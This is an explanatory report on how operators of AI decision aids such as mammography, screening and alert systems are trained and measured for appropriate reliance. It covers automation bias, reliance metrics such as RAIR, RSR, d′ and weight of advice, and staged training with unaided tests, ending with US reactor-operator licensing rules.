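# Training operators to rely appropriately on AI decision aids

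## What does it mean to rely on a decision aid appropriately?

A decision aid is software that gives a person advice, an alert or a classification and leaves the decision to that person. Radiologists use them to mark suspicious areas on mammograms, airport screeners to pick out possible weapons in X-rayed bags, nurses to spot patients who are getting worse, and military analysts to classify aircraft on a radar screen. The operator is the person who uses the aid's output at work and makes or approves the decision. No aid is always right, so the operator has to accept its advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong, usually without knowing at the time which it is.

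### The four outcomes

A driver is on her usual route to work when her navigation app advises her to leave the motorway at the next exit because traffic ahead has stopped. The app may be right, or its data may be half an hour old and the jam may have cleared. She can take the exit or stay on the motorway.

| | She takes the exit | She stays on the motorway |
|---|---|---|
| **The jam is real (advice right)** | Appropriate reliance: she avoids the jam | Under-reliance: she sits in the jam |
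| **The jam has cleared (advice wrong)** | Over-reliance: she makes a pointless detour | Appropriate reliance: she drives straight through |

Over-reliance is following wrong advice, under-reliance is rejecting right advice, and appropriate reliance is following right advice and rejecting wrong advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, adopts a definition that requires people both to tell correct advice from incorrect and to act on the difference. A nurse who suspects that an alert is false but follows it anyway meets only the first requirement. Some researchers use these terms more narrowly. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), over-reliance means giving up an initially correct answer for the aid's wrong one, so measuring it requires a record of the person's first answer.

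Operators who become more sceptical of an aid can make more errors. In an invented example, an aid gives yes-or-no advice on 1,000 cases and is right on 950. An operator who follows all of it makes 50 errors, all from over-reliance. After her supervisor warns her about the aid, she starts rejecting one piece of advice in ten, more or less at random. She avoids 5 of the 50 errors but rejects 95 right answers, so she makes 140 errors in total. A colleague who rejects only 60 pieces of advice, 40 of them wrong, makes 30 errors.

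He is better at discrimination: telling right advice from wrong, apart from how often he follows advice overall. With an accurate aid, scepticism without discrimination costs more than it saves. (The two kinds of error seldom cost the same, of course. A missed cancer is worse than an unnecessary second scan, and an operator may sensibly put up with many of one to avoid a few of the other.)

In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley defined four terms for how people handle automation of any kind. "Use" is voluntarily turning automation on or off, "misuse" is relying on it too much, and "disuse" is neglecting it. "Abuse" is when designers and managers automate a job without regard for how this affects the performance of the people still doing it. Parasuraman and Riley argued that disuse commonly results from false alarms, which often occur because designers forget how rare the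 target is. If one bag in 10,000 holds a weapon and the alarm sounds wrongly on 1% of harmless bags, a screener will get about a hundred false alarms for each real one and will probably stop taking the alarms seriously.

Relying on an aid too much and relying on it too little both do damage. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes an example of each. The cruise ship Royal Majesty drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation malfunctioned and the crew failed to step in. In paper mills, some operators rejected the automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

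### Automation bias, complacency and aversion

Automation bias is the tendency to let a machine's output replace one's own search for and weighing of evidence. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a classic flight-simulator study by Mosier and colleagues (1992). Pilots faced an engine fire, and an automated checklist wrongly advised them to shut down the engine that was not burning. Three quarters of the pilots with this checklist did so, although the cockpit instruments contradicted the advice. Among pilots with a traditional checklist, a quarter made the same mistake.

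Shutting down the good engine is a commission error, which means acting on wrong advice from the aid. An omission error is failing to act because the aid gave no alert. For example, a pilot on autopilot may not notice the aircraft drifting from its altitude because no warning has sounded, even though the altimeter plainly shows the drift. Omission errors are easy to forget because there is no bad advice to point to afterwards. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) was 71% alone and 39% with the AI. The study was small and had an unusually high number of AI errors, but it suggests that the absence of a prompt can affect readers much as an all-clear would.

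Jovchevski and colleagues also distinguish between weak and strong automation bias. In the weak form, the operator follows the aid without looking at easily available evidence. In the strong form, the operator sees contrary evidence but still defers to the aid. The researchers mention the American Patriot missile batteries that shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 in Iraq in 2003, killing three aircrew. Investigators found that the operators had accepted the system's classification after noticing that some of its displays were wrong. A habit of checking might correct the weak form, but it would do little for an operator who sees the conflict and assumes that the computer is right.

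Weak automation bias is similar to complacency, which is checking an automated system less than its reliability and the stakes warrant. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments and found that complacency occurs in both novices and experts when they have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. Automation bias does not require a second task, however. Jovchevski and colleagues cite later evidence of it among people doing a single task, such as reading a scan for cancer.

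People can also rely too little on a decision aid. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to discount or override a program's advice after seeing it make mistakes, even when the program does better than human judgement. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, under-reliance was more common than over-reliance. The teams missed 3.9% of their chances to accept a correct answer from the AI, and gave up a correct answer of their own on the AI's advice only 1.7% of the time. Over-reliance rose above 10%, though, when two AIs agreed on the same wrong answer. Which error is more common seems to depend on the task and the tool, so a course that assumes everyone trusts the machine too much may address the wrong problem.

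### Trust and reliance

Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, so the common phrase "trusts the machine too much" is a slightly misleading way to describe over-reliance. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Beliefs about the aid shape that attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an aid and still ignore it because she has no time to open it or because opening it is not worth the effort. Another may follow an aid that he only half trusts because he has little confidence in his own judgement.

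Trust can also be right on average but unhelpful for judging a particular piece of advice. Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do, and say it has good resolution when it rises and falls with the automation's capability. Suppose a radiologist believes, correctly, that her aid is right nine times in ten. Her trust is well calibrated. But if she trusts it just as much on the kind of image where it usually fails, her trust has poor resolution, and she will accept most of its errors. So even if a course changes people's answers on a trust questionnaire, they may not be any better at deciding when to accept or reject advice.

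### An experiment with 27 radiologists

The most readily cited figures on how large the problem can get come from mammography. *Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (*Radiology*, May 2023), reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with the help of what they believed was an AI system. For each image, they chose a category from BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast imaging findings, which helps doctors decide on the next step in care. The system suggested the correct category for all of the first 10 images, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it. Of the next 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong.

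Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* gives the three groups' levels of experience. The percentages are the average share of mammograms that the readers rated correctly.

| Readers | Mean experience with mammography | Advice right | Advice wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
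| 5 very experienced | about 130 months | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups performed almost equally well when the advice was right, so a hospital that tested its staff only on such cases would conclude that five months of practice is as good as ten years. When the advice was wrong, experience helped a good deal, but the veterans still misjudged more than half of the cases. The newcomers were also the readiest to follow the system when it suggested too high a category. They gave its accuracy a median score of 9 out of 10 and their own skill a 2, which partly explains this. The table also shows a little under-reliance, since every group turned down the right category in roughly one case out of five.

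The experiment shows convincingly that bad advice can mislead radiologists at every level of experience, but it doesn't estimate how often that happens in routine practice. The researchers chose the suggestions themselves instead of using an AI, and 12 of the 40 were wrong, which Sánchez notes is far worse than the systems in clinical use. No patient's care depended on the answers. The radiologists also never read the images without advice, so we can't tell how many of the 12 they would have got right alone, and a reader who rejected the wrong category could still have picked another wrong one.

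Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same incorrect advice harmed physicians' accuracy about equally whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert. Good aids also help. In a Swedish randomised trial with almost 106,000 women, screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two radiologists. Teaching operators to ignore such a tool would be a poor way to protect patients from its mistakes.

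### Why anyone proposes training

In most of these jobs the operator is the last check. Sánchez reviewed trials of AI for screening, detection and triage, and in all but one a clinician made the final decision, so any error the clinician missed would reach the patient. The exception was a trial of an autonomous test for diabetic eye disease.

Operators learn little from ordinary work about when to rely on an aid, and they learn less as the aid improves. If an aid is wrong once in 200 cases and a nurse sees 40 of its alerts on each of five shifts a week, she meets about one error a week and may never learn which alert it was. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes the same problem in process plants and cockpits. It argues that people do not monitor a machine effectively once it has run acceptably for a long time. They learn how a process can go wrong only through use and feedback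 on the results, and they remember little of what they are taught in a classroom without practical exercises. The most successful systems, where a person rarely has to step in, may therefore need the greatest investment in training. Bainbridge's point about feedback applies well to AI decision aids, but her point about attention applies only loosely, because her operators watched plants that ran themselves, whereas a radiologist still looks at every image.

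The editorial published with the mammography experiment in *Radiology* called for ongoing training and continuous feedback. But Parasuraman and Manzey had concluded in 2010 that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and that simple practice does not overcome complacency. If their conclusions held without exception, most courses for operators would be a waste of time.

Three questions remain. The first is how operators should train. Telling them about the aid's weaknesses may be enough, or they may need guided practice, in which they work through cases with the aid and learn the right answer afterwards. That practice might include seeded errors, which are wrong outputs that the trainer has planted to see who catches them. The second question is how an examiner can measure whether an operator has become better at telling good advice from bad, and what an unaided test, with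 the aid switched off, adds to that. The third is which results to believe, those from a vendor demonstration, where the seller chooses the cases, the users or the measure, or those from an independent assessment, which is designed, run and reported by people with no stake in the sale.

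## How is over-reliance measured?

Researchers usually measure reliance by having a person judge a case alone and record an answer, then see the aid's advice and make a final decision. Psychologists developed this procedure, known as the judge-advisor system, to study how people take advice from one another. Of the 22 experiments that *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* covers, 20 used some form of it. A few showed the advice together with the case and recorded only the final decision, which is closer to how many aids work but doesn't show what the person would have decided alone.

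### What the first answer adds

Suppose an airport screener decides which of 100 bags to search, with an aid that advises "search" or "pass". The aid is right on 80 bags and wrong on 20. She follows its advice on 76 of the 80 bags it gets right and 14 of the 20 it gets wrong, so she makes the correct decision on 82 bags.

If an examiner has only her final decisions, he can't tell whether the aid misled her on those 14 bags or she would have got them wrong anyway. The table below shows what he might find if she had written down her own answer before each piece of advice. Many researchers classify a case using only the advice and the final decision, which the review calls the traditional view. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) also use the answer given before the advice.

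| First answer | Advice | Final decision | Bags | Traditional view | Schemmer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 60 | Appropriate reliance | Not counted |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 0 | Under-reliance | Not counted |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 16 | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 4 | Under-reliance | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 6 | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance |
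| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 5 | Over-reliance | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 9 | Over-reliance | Not counted |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 | Appropriate reliance | Not counted |

The screener gave the same wrong answer as the aid on 14 bags. On 5 of them, she had first answered correctly and then switched to the aid's answer. On the other 9, she had already made the same mistake herself. Training in when to rely on the aid would address the first kind of error, but the second kind requires more practice at reading X-rays, so a trainer who sees only her final decisions may teach the wrong skill.

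Schemmer and colleagues leave out every case where the first answer matched the advice. If the first answer, the advice and the final decision are all the same, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the aid or on herself. This exclusion removes 69 of the 100 bags in this example from the sample.

Asking for a first answer may also change the behaviour that the examiner wants to measure. A screener who has to commit herself will look at the bag properly, which she might not do at work if the advice is already on the screen. Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, cite experiments in which delaying the advice reduced over-reliance, so a three-step test could make an operator look more careful than she is. The evidence is mixed, though. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, describe a study by Fogliato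 and colleagues in which people predicted whether defendants would be rearrested. Those who answered before seeing the advice were about as accurate as those who saw it straight away. (Guo and colleagues' own analysis casts some doubt on how alike the two groups were.)

Alternatively, researchers can have people answer all the cases alone, then answer the same cases again with advice. This records their unaided answers without interrupting their work with the aid, but people may remember what they answered the first time.

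### Rates of following and switching

The simplest measures are all fractions of cases. Here they are for the screener, with her results from the table above.

| Measure | Formula | Screener |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | final decisions that match the advice ÷ all decisions | 90/100 = 90% |
| Over-reliance rate | wrong outputs followed ÷ all wrong outputs | 14/20 = 70% |
| Under-reliance rate | right outputs rejected ÷ all right outputs | 4/80 = 5% |
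| Switch rate | changes to the aid's answer ÷ first answers that differed from the advice | 21/31 = 68% |
| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | wrong first answers changed to match right advice ÷ wrong first answers that met right advice | 16/20 = 80% |
| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | right first answers kept against wrong advice ÷ right first answers that met wrong advice | 6/11 = 55% |

The agreement rate doesn't account for whether the advice was right. A screener who agrees with an accurate aid 90% of the time may be following it blindly, or she may be reaching the right answers herself. The switch rate excludes the cases where she and the aid agreed from the start, but it still counts sensible changes of mind along with harmful ones. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) adds a measure of accuracy on the cases where the first answer differed from the advice. The screener ended up right on 22 of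 those 31 bags, or 71%.

Over-reliance and under-reliance rates account for whether the advice was right, but their denominators vary from study to study. The screener's over-reliance can correctly be reported as 70% of the wrong outputs, 14% of all the bags, or 45% of the cases in which the screener's first answer was right and the advice was wrong. Before comparing two tools or two courses, a reader should check which denominator each study used.

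RAIR and RSR, the two measures that Schemmer and colleagues proposed, have to be read together. An operator who never changes her mind has an RSR of 100% and a RAIR of zero, and one who always switches to the aid's answer has the reverse. In a yes-or-no task, an operator who switches at random on 30% of disagreements will have a RAIR of about 30% and an RSR of about 70%. The two figures add up to 100% whenever switching is unrelated to whether the advice is right, so the amount above 100% shows how well the operator tells right advice from wrong.

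In their own experiment, Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people online to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and chose 16 reviews for each person so that the AI was right on half. Without explanations, participants had a RAIR of 29.6% and an RSR of 71.9%. This means they switched 29.6% of the time when the advice was right and 28.1% of the time when it was wrong, so they were reluctant to change their minds and barely distinguished right advice from wrong. The researchers, however, took the high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice.

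A second group saw the advice with the words that had influenced the AI highlighted. Their RAIR was 38.9%, a difference of borderline statistical significance, and their RSR was 69.5%, too close to the other group's to count as a change. This group showed a little discrimination, about 8 points. Explanations don't always have this effect. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised RAIR compared with feature-based explanations, but RSR was lower with examples than with no explanation, so reporting only RAIR would have made the examples look successful.

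When the answer is a number, people can move part of the way towards the advice. Researchers then use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

Suppose a radiologist estimates a child's bone age from a hand X-ray at 10 years, the aid gives 12, and she settles on 11. The weight of advice is (11 − 10) ÷ (12 − 10), or 0.5. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the aid, and 1 would mean she adopted its answer. The measure doesn't show whether she was right to change her estimate. If the true figure was 10, the advice made her estimate worse, and if it was 12, she should have moved further. The formula is also undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, and can give extreme values when the two nearly match.

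In a yes-or-no decision, people can't move partway toward the advice, but their confidence can change. Cao and colleagues had people screen photographs of skin for cancer and rate their confidence before and after receiving advice. Confidence ratings can reveal influence that the final answers would miss, such as when someone keeps her answer but is no longer sure of it.

### Discrimination and bias

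Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people tell signals from noise, separately measures an operator's discrimination (how well she tells right advice from wrong) and her overall readiness to follow advice. Here, right advice is the signal, and the operator reports a signal by following the advice.

The formulas use the function z, which converts a share into a position on the normal distribution (the bell curve), in standard deviations from the middle. z(50%) is 0, z(95%) is about 1.64 and z(40%) is about −0.25. Let H be the share of right outputs that the operator follows, and F the share of wrong outputs that she follows. Then:

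- discrimination: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- bias: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

A d′ of zero means the operator is as likely to follow wrong advice as right advice, and a higher d′ means she is better at telling them apart. A negative c means she leans towards following advice, and a positive c means she leans towards rejecting it. Leaning towards following is a good idea when the aid is right four times out of five.

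Before training, the screener has H = 95% and F = 70%, so d′ is 1.64 − 0.52, or about 1.12. Suppose she then takes one of two courses. The first teaches her only to be suspicious of the aid, and the second teaches her what its mistakes look like.

| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 82% | 1.1 | −1.1 |
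| After the course in suspicion | 64 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 76% | 1.1 | −0.3 |
| After the course in discrimination | 76 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 88% | 1.9 | −0.7 |

Both courses cut the operator's over-reliance from 70% to 40%, but the course in suspicion made her worse at her job. The training department would miss this if it reported only over-reliance. She now rejects 16 right outputs, up from 4, and her accuracy is 76%, below the 80% she would get by following every output without looking at the bags. Her d′ has hardly changed, because she is no better at telling which advice is wrong. After the course in discrimination, her d′ rises to about 1.9 and she makes 12 mistakes, down from 18.

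Comparing accuracy alone would have identified the right course here, but accuracy depends on how often the aid is wrong. Suppose the examiner adds seeded errors to the test until the aid is wrong in half the cases, and the screener follows right and wrong advice at the same rates as before. The course in suspicion would then raise her accuracy from 62.5% to 70%. The course would look like a success, but when she went back to an aid that is right 80% of the time, she would do worse than before the course. Because d′ is calculated from the two rates separately, changing the mix of cases doesn't change it, as long as the cases are equally difficult and she behaves in the same way.

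The d′ measure has problems too. Its formula assumes that the operator's impressions of right and wrong advice follow two bell curves of equal width, which an examiner can't check from one pair of rates. If the operator follows every right output, z(H) is infinite, and researchers have to adjust the counts slightly to get an answer. Small samples are a bigger problem. Following 8 of 20 wrong outputs is compatible with a true rate from about 20% to 64%, so a single test of this size can't establish much about one person. The number of seeded errors a test needs depends on how precise the result has to be.

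An operator's d′ can also improve without her learning anything about the aid. If she gets better at reading X-rays, she will disagree with more of the aid's wrong outputs and fewer of its right ones. This still improves safety, but researchers can identify the cause only by looking at her first answers or testing her with the aid switched off.

### Advice on used cars

A recent experiment shows how following an aid more can be mistaken for relying on it more appropriately. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge whether the prices in used-car advertisements were reasonable or too high. All of them had experience of buying or assessing used cars, but none did it professionally. Each participant saw 16 cars, with advice from an AI model that was right on 75% of them.

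One group of 60 saw only the overall advice. Another 60 also saw what the model had concluded from the photographs alone and from the technical details alone, with a written explanation for each conclusion. (Two more groups had either the separate conclusions or the explanation.)

| | Overall advice only | Separate conclusions and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 67.8% | 77.4% |
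| Overrode wrong advice | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| Final decision correct | 61.8% | 66.9% |

Accuracy rose by 5 points, but people followed wrong advice more often as well as right advice. They lost 0.88 points in overriding wrong advice for every point they gained in following right advice. If they had just agreed with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong, they would have lost one point for each point gained. The signal-detection formula gives a d′ of about 0.3 for the first group and 0.4 for the second, so neither group was very good at telling right advice from wrong.

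Accuracy improved because the AI was better at the task than the participants. Following every recommendation would have given 75% accuracy, more than any group achieved. Mishra and colleagues connect this with what Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) call the blind-adherence paradox, in which anything that makes people follow an aid more will raise accuracy if the aid is right more often than not, even if they are no better at catching its mistakes. If the participants had been better than the AI, the same display could have lowered their accuracy.

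The researchers also found that people were responding to agreement between the model's conclusions. When a car's photographs and technical details had led the model to the same conclusion, people who saw the separate conclusions followed right advice more often (80.0% of the time, up from 70.8%) but overrode wrong advice less often (25.0%, down from 37.5%). When the conclusions disagreed, showing them made no difference. Agreement didn't make the AI more likely to be right, because the researchers had chosen the cars so that it was right 75% of the time whether its conclusions agreed or not.

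The fall in overriding is less certain than the rise in following. Only a quarter of the cases had wrong advice, and the differences in overriding across the four groups could have been due to chance. When the researchers pooled the groups to test the separate conclusions alone, overriding fell from 41.9% to 35.8%, which was just statistically significant. The figures also compare different people, not the same people before and after a change. Mishra and colleagues recorded no first answers, so some overriding may be people sticking to an opinion they already had, and some apparent following may be coincidence.

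### The rational benchmark

Guo and colleagues start from a contradiction in how researchers describe reliance. In many experiments, people with an aid do better than people alone but worse than the aid alone, which suggests they should have followed it more. Yet when researchers examine individual cases, they often find that most of the loss came from accepting wrong advice, and conclude that people relied on the aid too much.

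Guo and colleagues compare the operator with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same case, the operator's first answer and the aid's advice. This decision-maker knows how likely each answer is to be right and always picks the likelier one. The reliance level is how often someone goes with the aid when it disagrees with the operator's first answer. By their definition, an operator over-relies if her reliance level is higher than the ideal decision-maker's, so the term describes her decisions overall rather than what she did in a particular case.

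The method needs four scores:

- R₀, the baseline: the score from always following the aid or always following one's own first answer, whichever is better
- R, the benchmark: the score of the ideal decision-maker
- Rₘ: the best score anyone could get while following the aid exactly as often as the operator did
- B: the operator's actual score

The gap between R and R₀ is the most that combining person and aid could add. Guo and colleagues express the operator's losses as shares of it:

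- reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) ÷ (R − R₀)
- discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) ÷ (R − R₀)

For example, suppose a radiologist and her aid agree on 60 of 100 scans and are right on all of them. They disagree on 20 sharp scans, where the aid is right on 16, and on 20 blurred scans, where she is right on 16. Always following the aid gives 80 correct readings, as does always following the radiologist. An ideal decision-maker would follow the aid on the sharp scans and the radiologist on the blurred ones, and get 92 right.

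Suppose she follows the aid on 30 of the 40 disagreements, regardless of how sharp the scan is. She can expect to get 80 scans right. If she still followed it on 30 but chose the best 30, she would get 86 right. Of the 12 scans she could have gained, she loses 6 because she follows the aid too often and 6 because she follows it on the wrong scans. Her reliance loss and discrimination loss are therefore 50% each.

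Her supervisor now tells her to be more sceptical, and she follows the aid on only 20 disagreements, still without regard to the scan. The ideal decision-maker would follow it just as often, so her reliance loss is zero. But she still gets only 80 scans right, and her discrimination loss has risen to 100%. Changing how often she follows the aid won't help her unless she learns to look at the sharpness of the scan.

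Guo and colleagues applied the method to three published experiments. In one, Bansal and colleagues gave people AI advice on multiple-choice questions from the American law school admission test. Explaining the advice didn't improve people's results, and Bansal and colleagues suspected this was because explanations led to over-reliance. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI too often, but this lowered their performance very little. Nearly all of the loss in performance came from following the AI on the wrong questions. Guo and colleagues therefore suggest designing explanations to show where the AI is likely to fail, rather than to raise or lower trust in general.

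In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker gained little by considering their answers. Such an experiment is poorly suited to finding good teamwork between people and AI, whatever training people get. Counting over-reliance case by case would not have revealed how little the participants' answers could add.

The method requires the operator's first answers and enough cases to estimate how likely the person and the aid are to be right on each kind of case. When every case is different, as with text or medical images, researchers can't estimate these probabilities directly. For their main results, Guo and colleagues treated the observed outcomes as if they were certain, which lets the ideal decision-maker benefit from hindsight. This makes the benchmark too high, so some of the discrimination loss is unavoidable.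 They repeated the analysis with similar cases grouped together, which gives a lower benchmark, and reached the same conclusions. Schemmer and colleagues similarly note that if an aid's errors are random, with no pattern to recognise, even the most skilled person can't catch them.

### Watching what operators check

All these measures use operators' answers, but an examiner can also watch what operators do before they answer: how quickly they accept the advice, how long they look at it, and whether they open the original data. This is the most direct way to observe complacency, and it works even when the aid is right. A nurse who accepts 50 correct alerts in a row without opening a patient's chart has a perfect record, but she will probably accept the next false alert too.

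An examiner needs a standard to judge whether an operator checked enough. In their experiments on training, Bahner and colleagues used the share of the necessary checks that the operator carried out. Counting clicks or seconds alone can mislead, because an expert may need one glance where a novice needs a minute, and a slow answer may only mean that the operator was tired or distracted. Cao and colleagues list speed of acceptance and time spent looking at the advice among the measures of reliance, but neither shows whether the reliance was appropriate.

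People can also look at the evidence without using it. An examiner who tracked the eyes of the Patriot crews might have concluded that they checked thoroughly. But without any record of checking, it is hard to explain people's mistakes. Mishra and colleagues didn't record whether participants looked at the separate conclusions about each car, so they can't tell whether people ignored the disagreements or never saw them.

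Checking measures are also useful for omission errors, where there is no advice to accept or reject. If an aid marks nothing on a scan and the radiologist misses a tumour, the formulas above apply only if the examiner counts the absence of a mark as advice that the scan is clear. Those cases are best reported separately, because an operator may question every alert and still not search the scans that the aid leaves unmarked.

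### Trust questionnaires

Questionnaires are cheap and quick, and organisations that want to know how staff will use a tool often start with them. Schemmer and colleagues asked participants to rate statements such as "I think I can trust the AI" on a seven-point scale. The average rating was 4.45 without explanations and 4.40 with them. Yet participants with explanations were about a third more likely to take correct advice when their first answer was wrong, a difference in behaviour that the questionnaire alone would not have revealed.

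People's reports of their own reliance are somewhat related to their behavior. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who said they relied more on the AI also followed its recommendations more often. The correlation was 0.425, so the questionnaire accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the advice. Even a much stronger correlation would not show that they followed it at the right times.

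In 2023 the US Defense Department founded the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation to help the armed forces evaluate military AI, according to GovCIO Media's *DOD is Standing Up a Pilot Center to Help Assess AI Trustworthiness*. In *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025) describe an Army laboratory's work in this effort. They collected data from 114 soldiers at six events, from a tabletop wargame to live-fire exercises with armed drones and four-legged robots. Most of these systems are weapons rather than decision aids, although one event included AI mission-planning software.

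The laboratory wrote its own questionnaire because the existing ones came mostly from civilians, or from young military personnel with little experience of operations. It asked soldiers to compare the AI with a "battle buddy", for example at providing covering fire or avoiding shooting their own side. The researchers then used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups questions people answer in similar ways. If the questions all measure trust, people who score high on some should usually score high on the others. Three of the four groups made sense: how well the system follows the mission plan, how dangerous it is, and how it compares with a soldier. The fourth contained positive questions about trust, but these ran in the opposite direction to what the researchers expected. They concluded that this version of the questionnaire "may not be a clear measure of trust", and partly blamed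 confusing questions and questions that asked two things at once.

Even a perfect questionnaire couldn't show on its own whether trust is calibrated, because an assessor also needs to know how well the system performs in the same conditions. At one live-fire event, the researchers put soldiers into three groups that used the same kind of drone with different degrees of success. This was a sensible way to see whether trust follows performance, but the exercise ended when all three drones had broken. The researchers also fitted soldiers with cameras and audio recorders and spent a month with them, from before their training until after the exercises. Those recordings may eventually reveal more about reliance than the questionnaire does, but Mezzacappa and colleagues were still analysing them when they wrote their paper.

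## How is training staged from study to unaided test?

Staged training divides a course into steps and lets trainees move on only once they have shown they are ready. A course for a decision aid might begin by checking that trainees can do the job without it. They then study how the aid works and where it fails, and practise using it on cases while a trainer tells them the right answers. Finally, they take a test without the trainer's help, with the aid off for part of the time.

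### What each stage is for

Study teaches trainees facts that they would be slow to discover at work. If an aid often misses a collapsed lung when the patient was X-rayed lying down, a radiographer who sees two such patients a month may take years to notice the pattern. *Task 5*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO), recommends teaching staff the basics of machine learning, the system's strengths and limits, what its error measures mean, and how to apply a statistical result to an individual. It also recommends teaching them about two opposite biases, deferring to the system too readily and dismissing it out of general distrust.

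Before moving on, the trainee should be able to explain what the aid looks for, what it ignores and which cases it tends to get wrong. A quiz can test this knowledge, but not whether she will use it when the aid gives a wrong answer.

In guided practice, the operator works through real cases in which the aid made errors and learns whether she caught them, feedback she would rarely get in ordinary work. She is ready for the test when she catches most of the aid's wrong outputs without starting to reject correct ones.

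During practice, a trainer can give hints, allow extra time, warn that a batch contains errors, and reveal the answer after each case. It makes sense to withdraw this help gradually. Trainees who hear the answer after every case can keep correcting their mistakes without learning to doubt the AI's advice before the answer is revealed. But if the trainer removes all the help at once and they do badly, the trainer won't know which kind of help they were depending on.

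The operator's employer uses the test to judge whether she can work unsupervised. She takes part of it with the aid, so the employer can see how she handles its advice, and the rest without it, to check whether she can do the job when the aid is unavailable or fails to raise an alert.

Requiring a pass at each step also helps a trainer find the cause of an error. If the airport screener in the earlier example had started with an unaided test, her trainer would have known right away that she needed more practice reading X-rays.

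### Should trainees learn the task first?

Operators often catch wrong advice by seeing that it conflicts with the evidence, so they need to be able to read the evidence themselves. This may be why the most experienced readers in the mammography experiment coped best with wrong advice. A trainee who always has an accurate aid may never need to search an image herself, and so may never learn how.

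Skill at the task isn't enough, though. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cites studies of drivers who started using driver-assistance systems without training. Some misused or misunderstood the systems after only a few encounters. In at least one study, drivers who had first used a more capable system carried their trust over to other systems that might be less capable. These people could already drive but lacked knowledge of the system, which is a reason to have even experienced staff study a system before they use it.

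There is also a case for introducing the aid on the first day. The trainee will do the job with the aid, so she needs to learn to work with it, and habits she forms without it may be hard to change. Learning to read scans well takes years, and withholding an aid as good as the one in the Swedish breast-screening trial for that long could harm patients. Some aids also do tasks that no person can do unaided, such as estimating a patient's risk from hundreds of measurements, so testing trainees on those tasks without the aid would only show that people can't do them.

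The disagreement depends largely on how an operator could catch the aid's mistakes. If the mistakes are visible in the case, as when the aid misses a tumour on an X-ray, she needs to be able to find tumours herself. If she can recognise them only by knowing about the aid, for example that its risk score is meaningless when a blood test is missing, studying the aid matters more than practising the task without it.

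For image tasks, a reasonable compromise is to let beginners use the aid early but make them record their own answer before they see its advice. They get the benefit of the aid, and the trainer can track their unaided skill from the first week. Beginners would still have to show they can do the task alone before working unsupervised.

Neither Kahn and colleagues nor the nuclear and Army documents describing the best-known staged programmes report a direct comparison of staged and unstaged training. For that, researchers would train some new staff in stages, give others the aid from the first day, and give both groups the same tests with and without it. Without such a comparison, the case for staging as a whole rests on reasoning, research into single stages, and the practice of other professions.

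### Reactor operators and gunnery crews

In the United States, only people licensed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), or trainees in the presence of a licensed operator, may operate the controls of a nuclear power reactor. Part 55 of the NRC's regulations requires license applicants to pass a written examination and an operating test.

The written examination covers reactor theory and the plant's systems and procedures, and the pass mark is 80%. The operating test has two parts. In the walk-through, the applicant carries out or talks through individual tasks with an examiner in the control room and around the plant. In the simulator, a crew deals with failed instruments, broken equipment and a major emergency while examiners watch. The plant's owner may write the examination, but the NRC must approve it, and NRC examiners conduct the operating test for new applicants.

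Applicants who fail can reapply after two months. They must wait six months after a second failure and two years after a third. An applicant who passed only the written examination or only the operating test can ask to be excused from that part. Licensed operators take an operating test every year and a written examination at least every two years.

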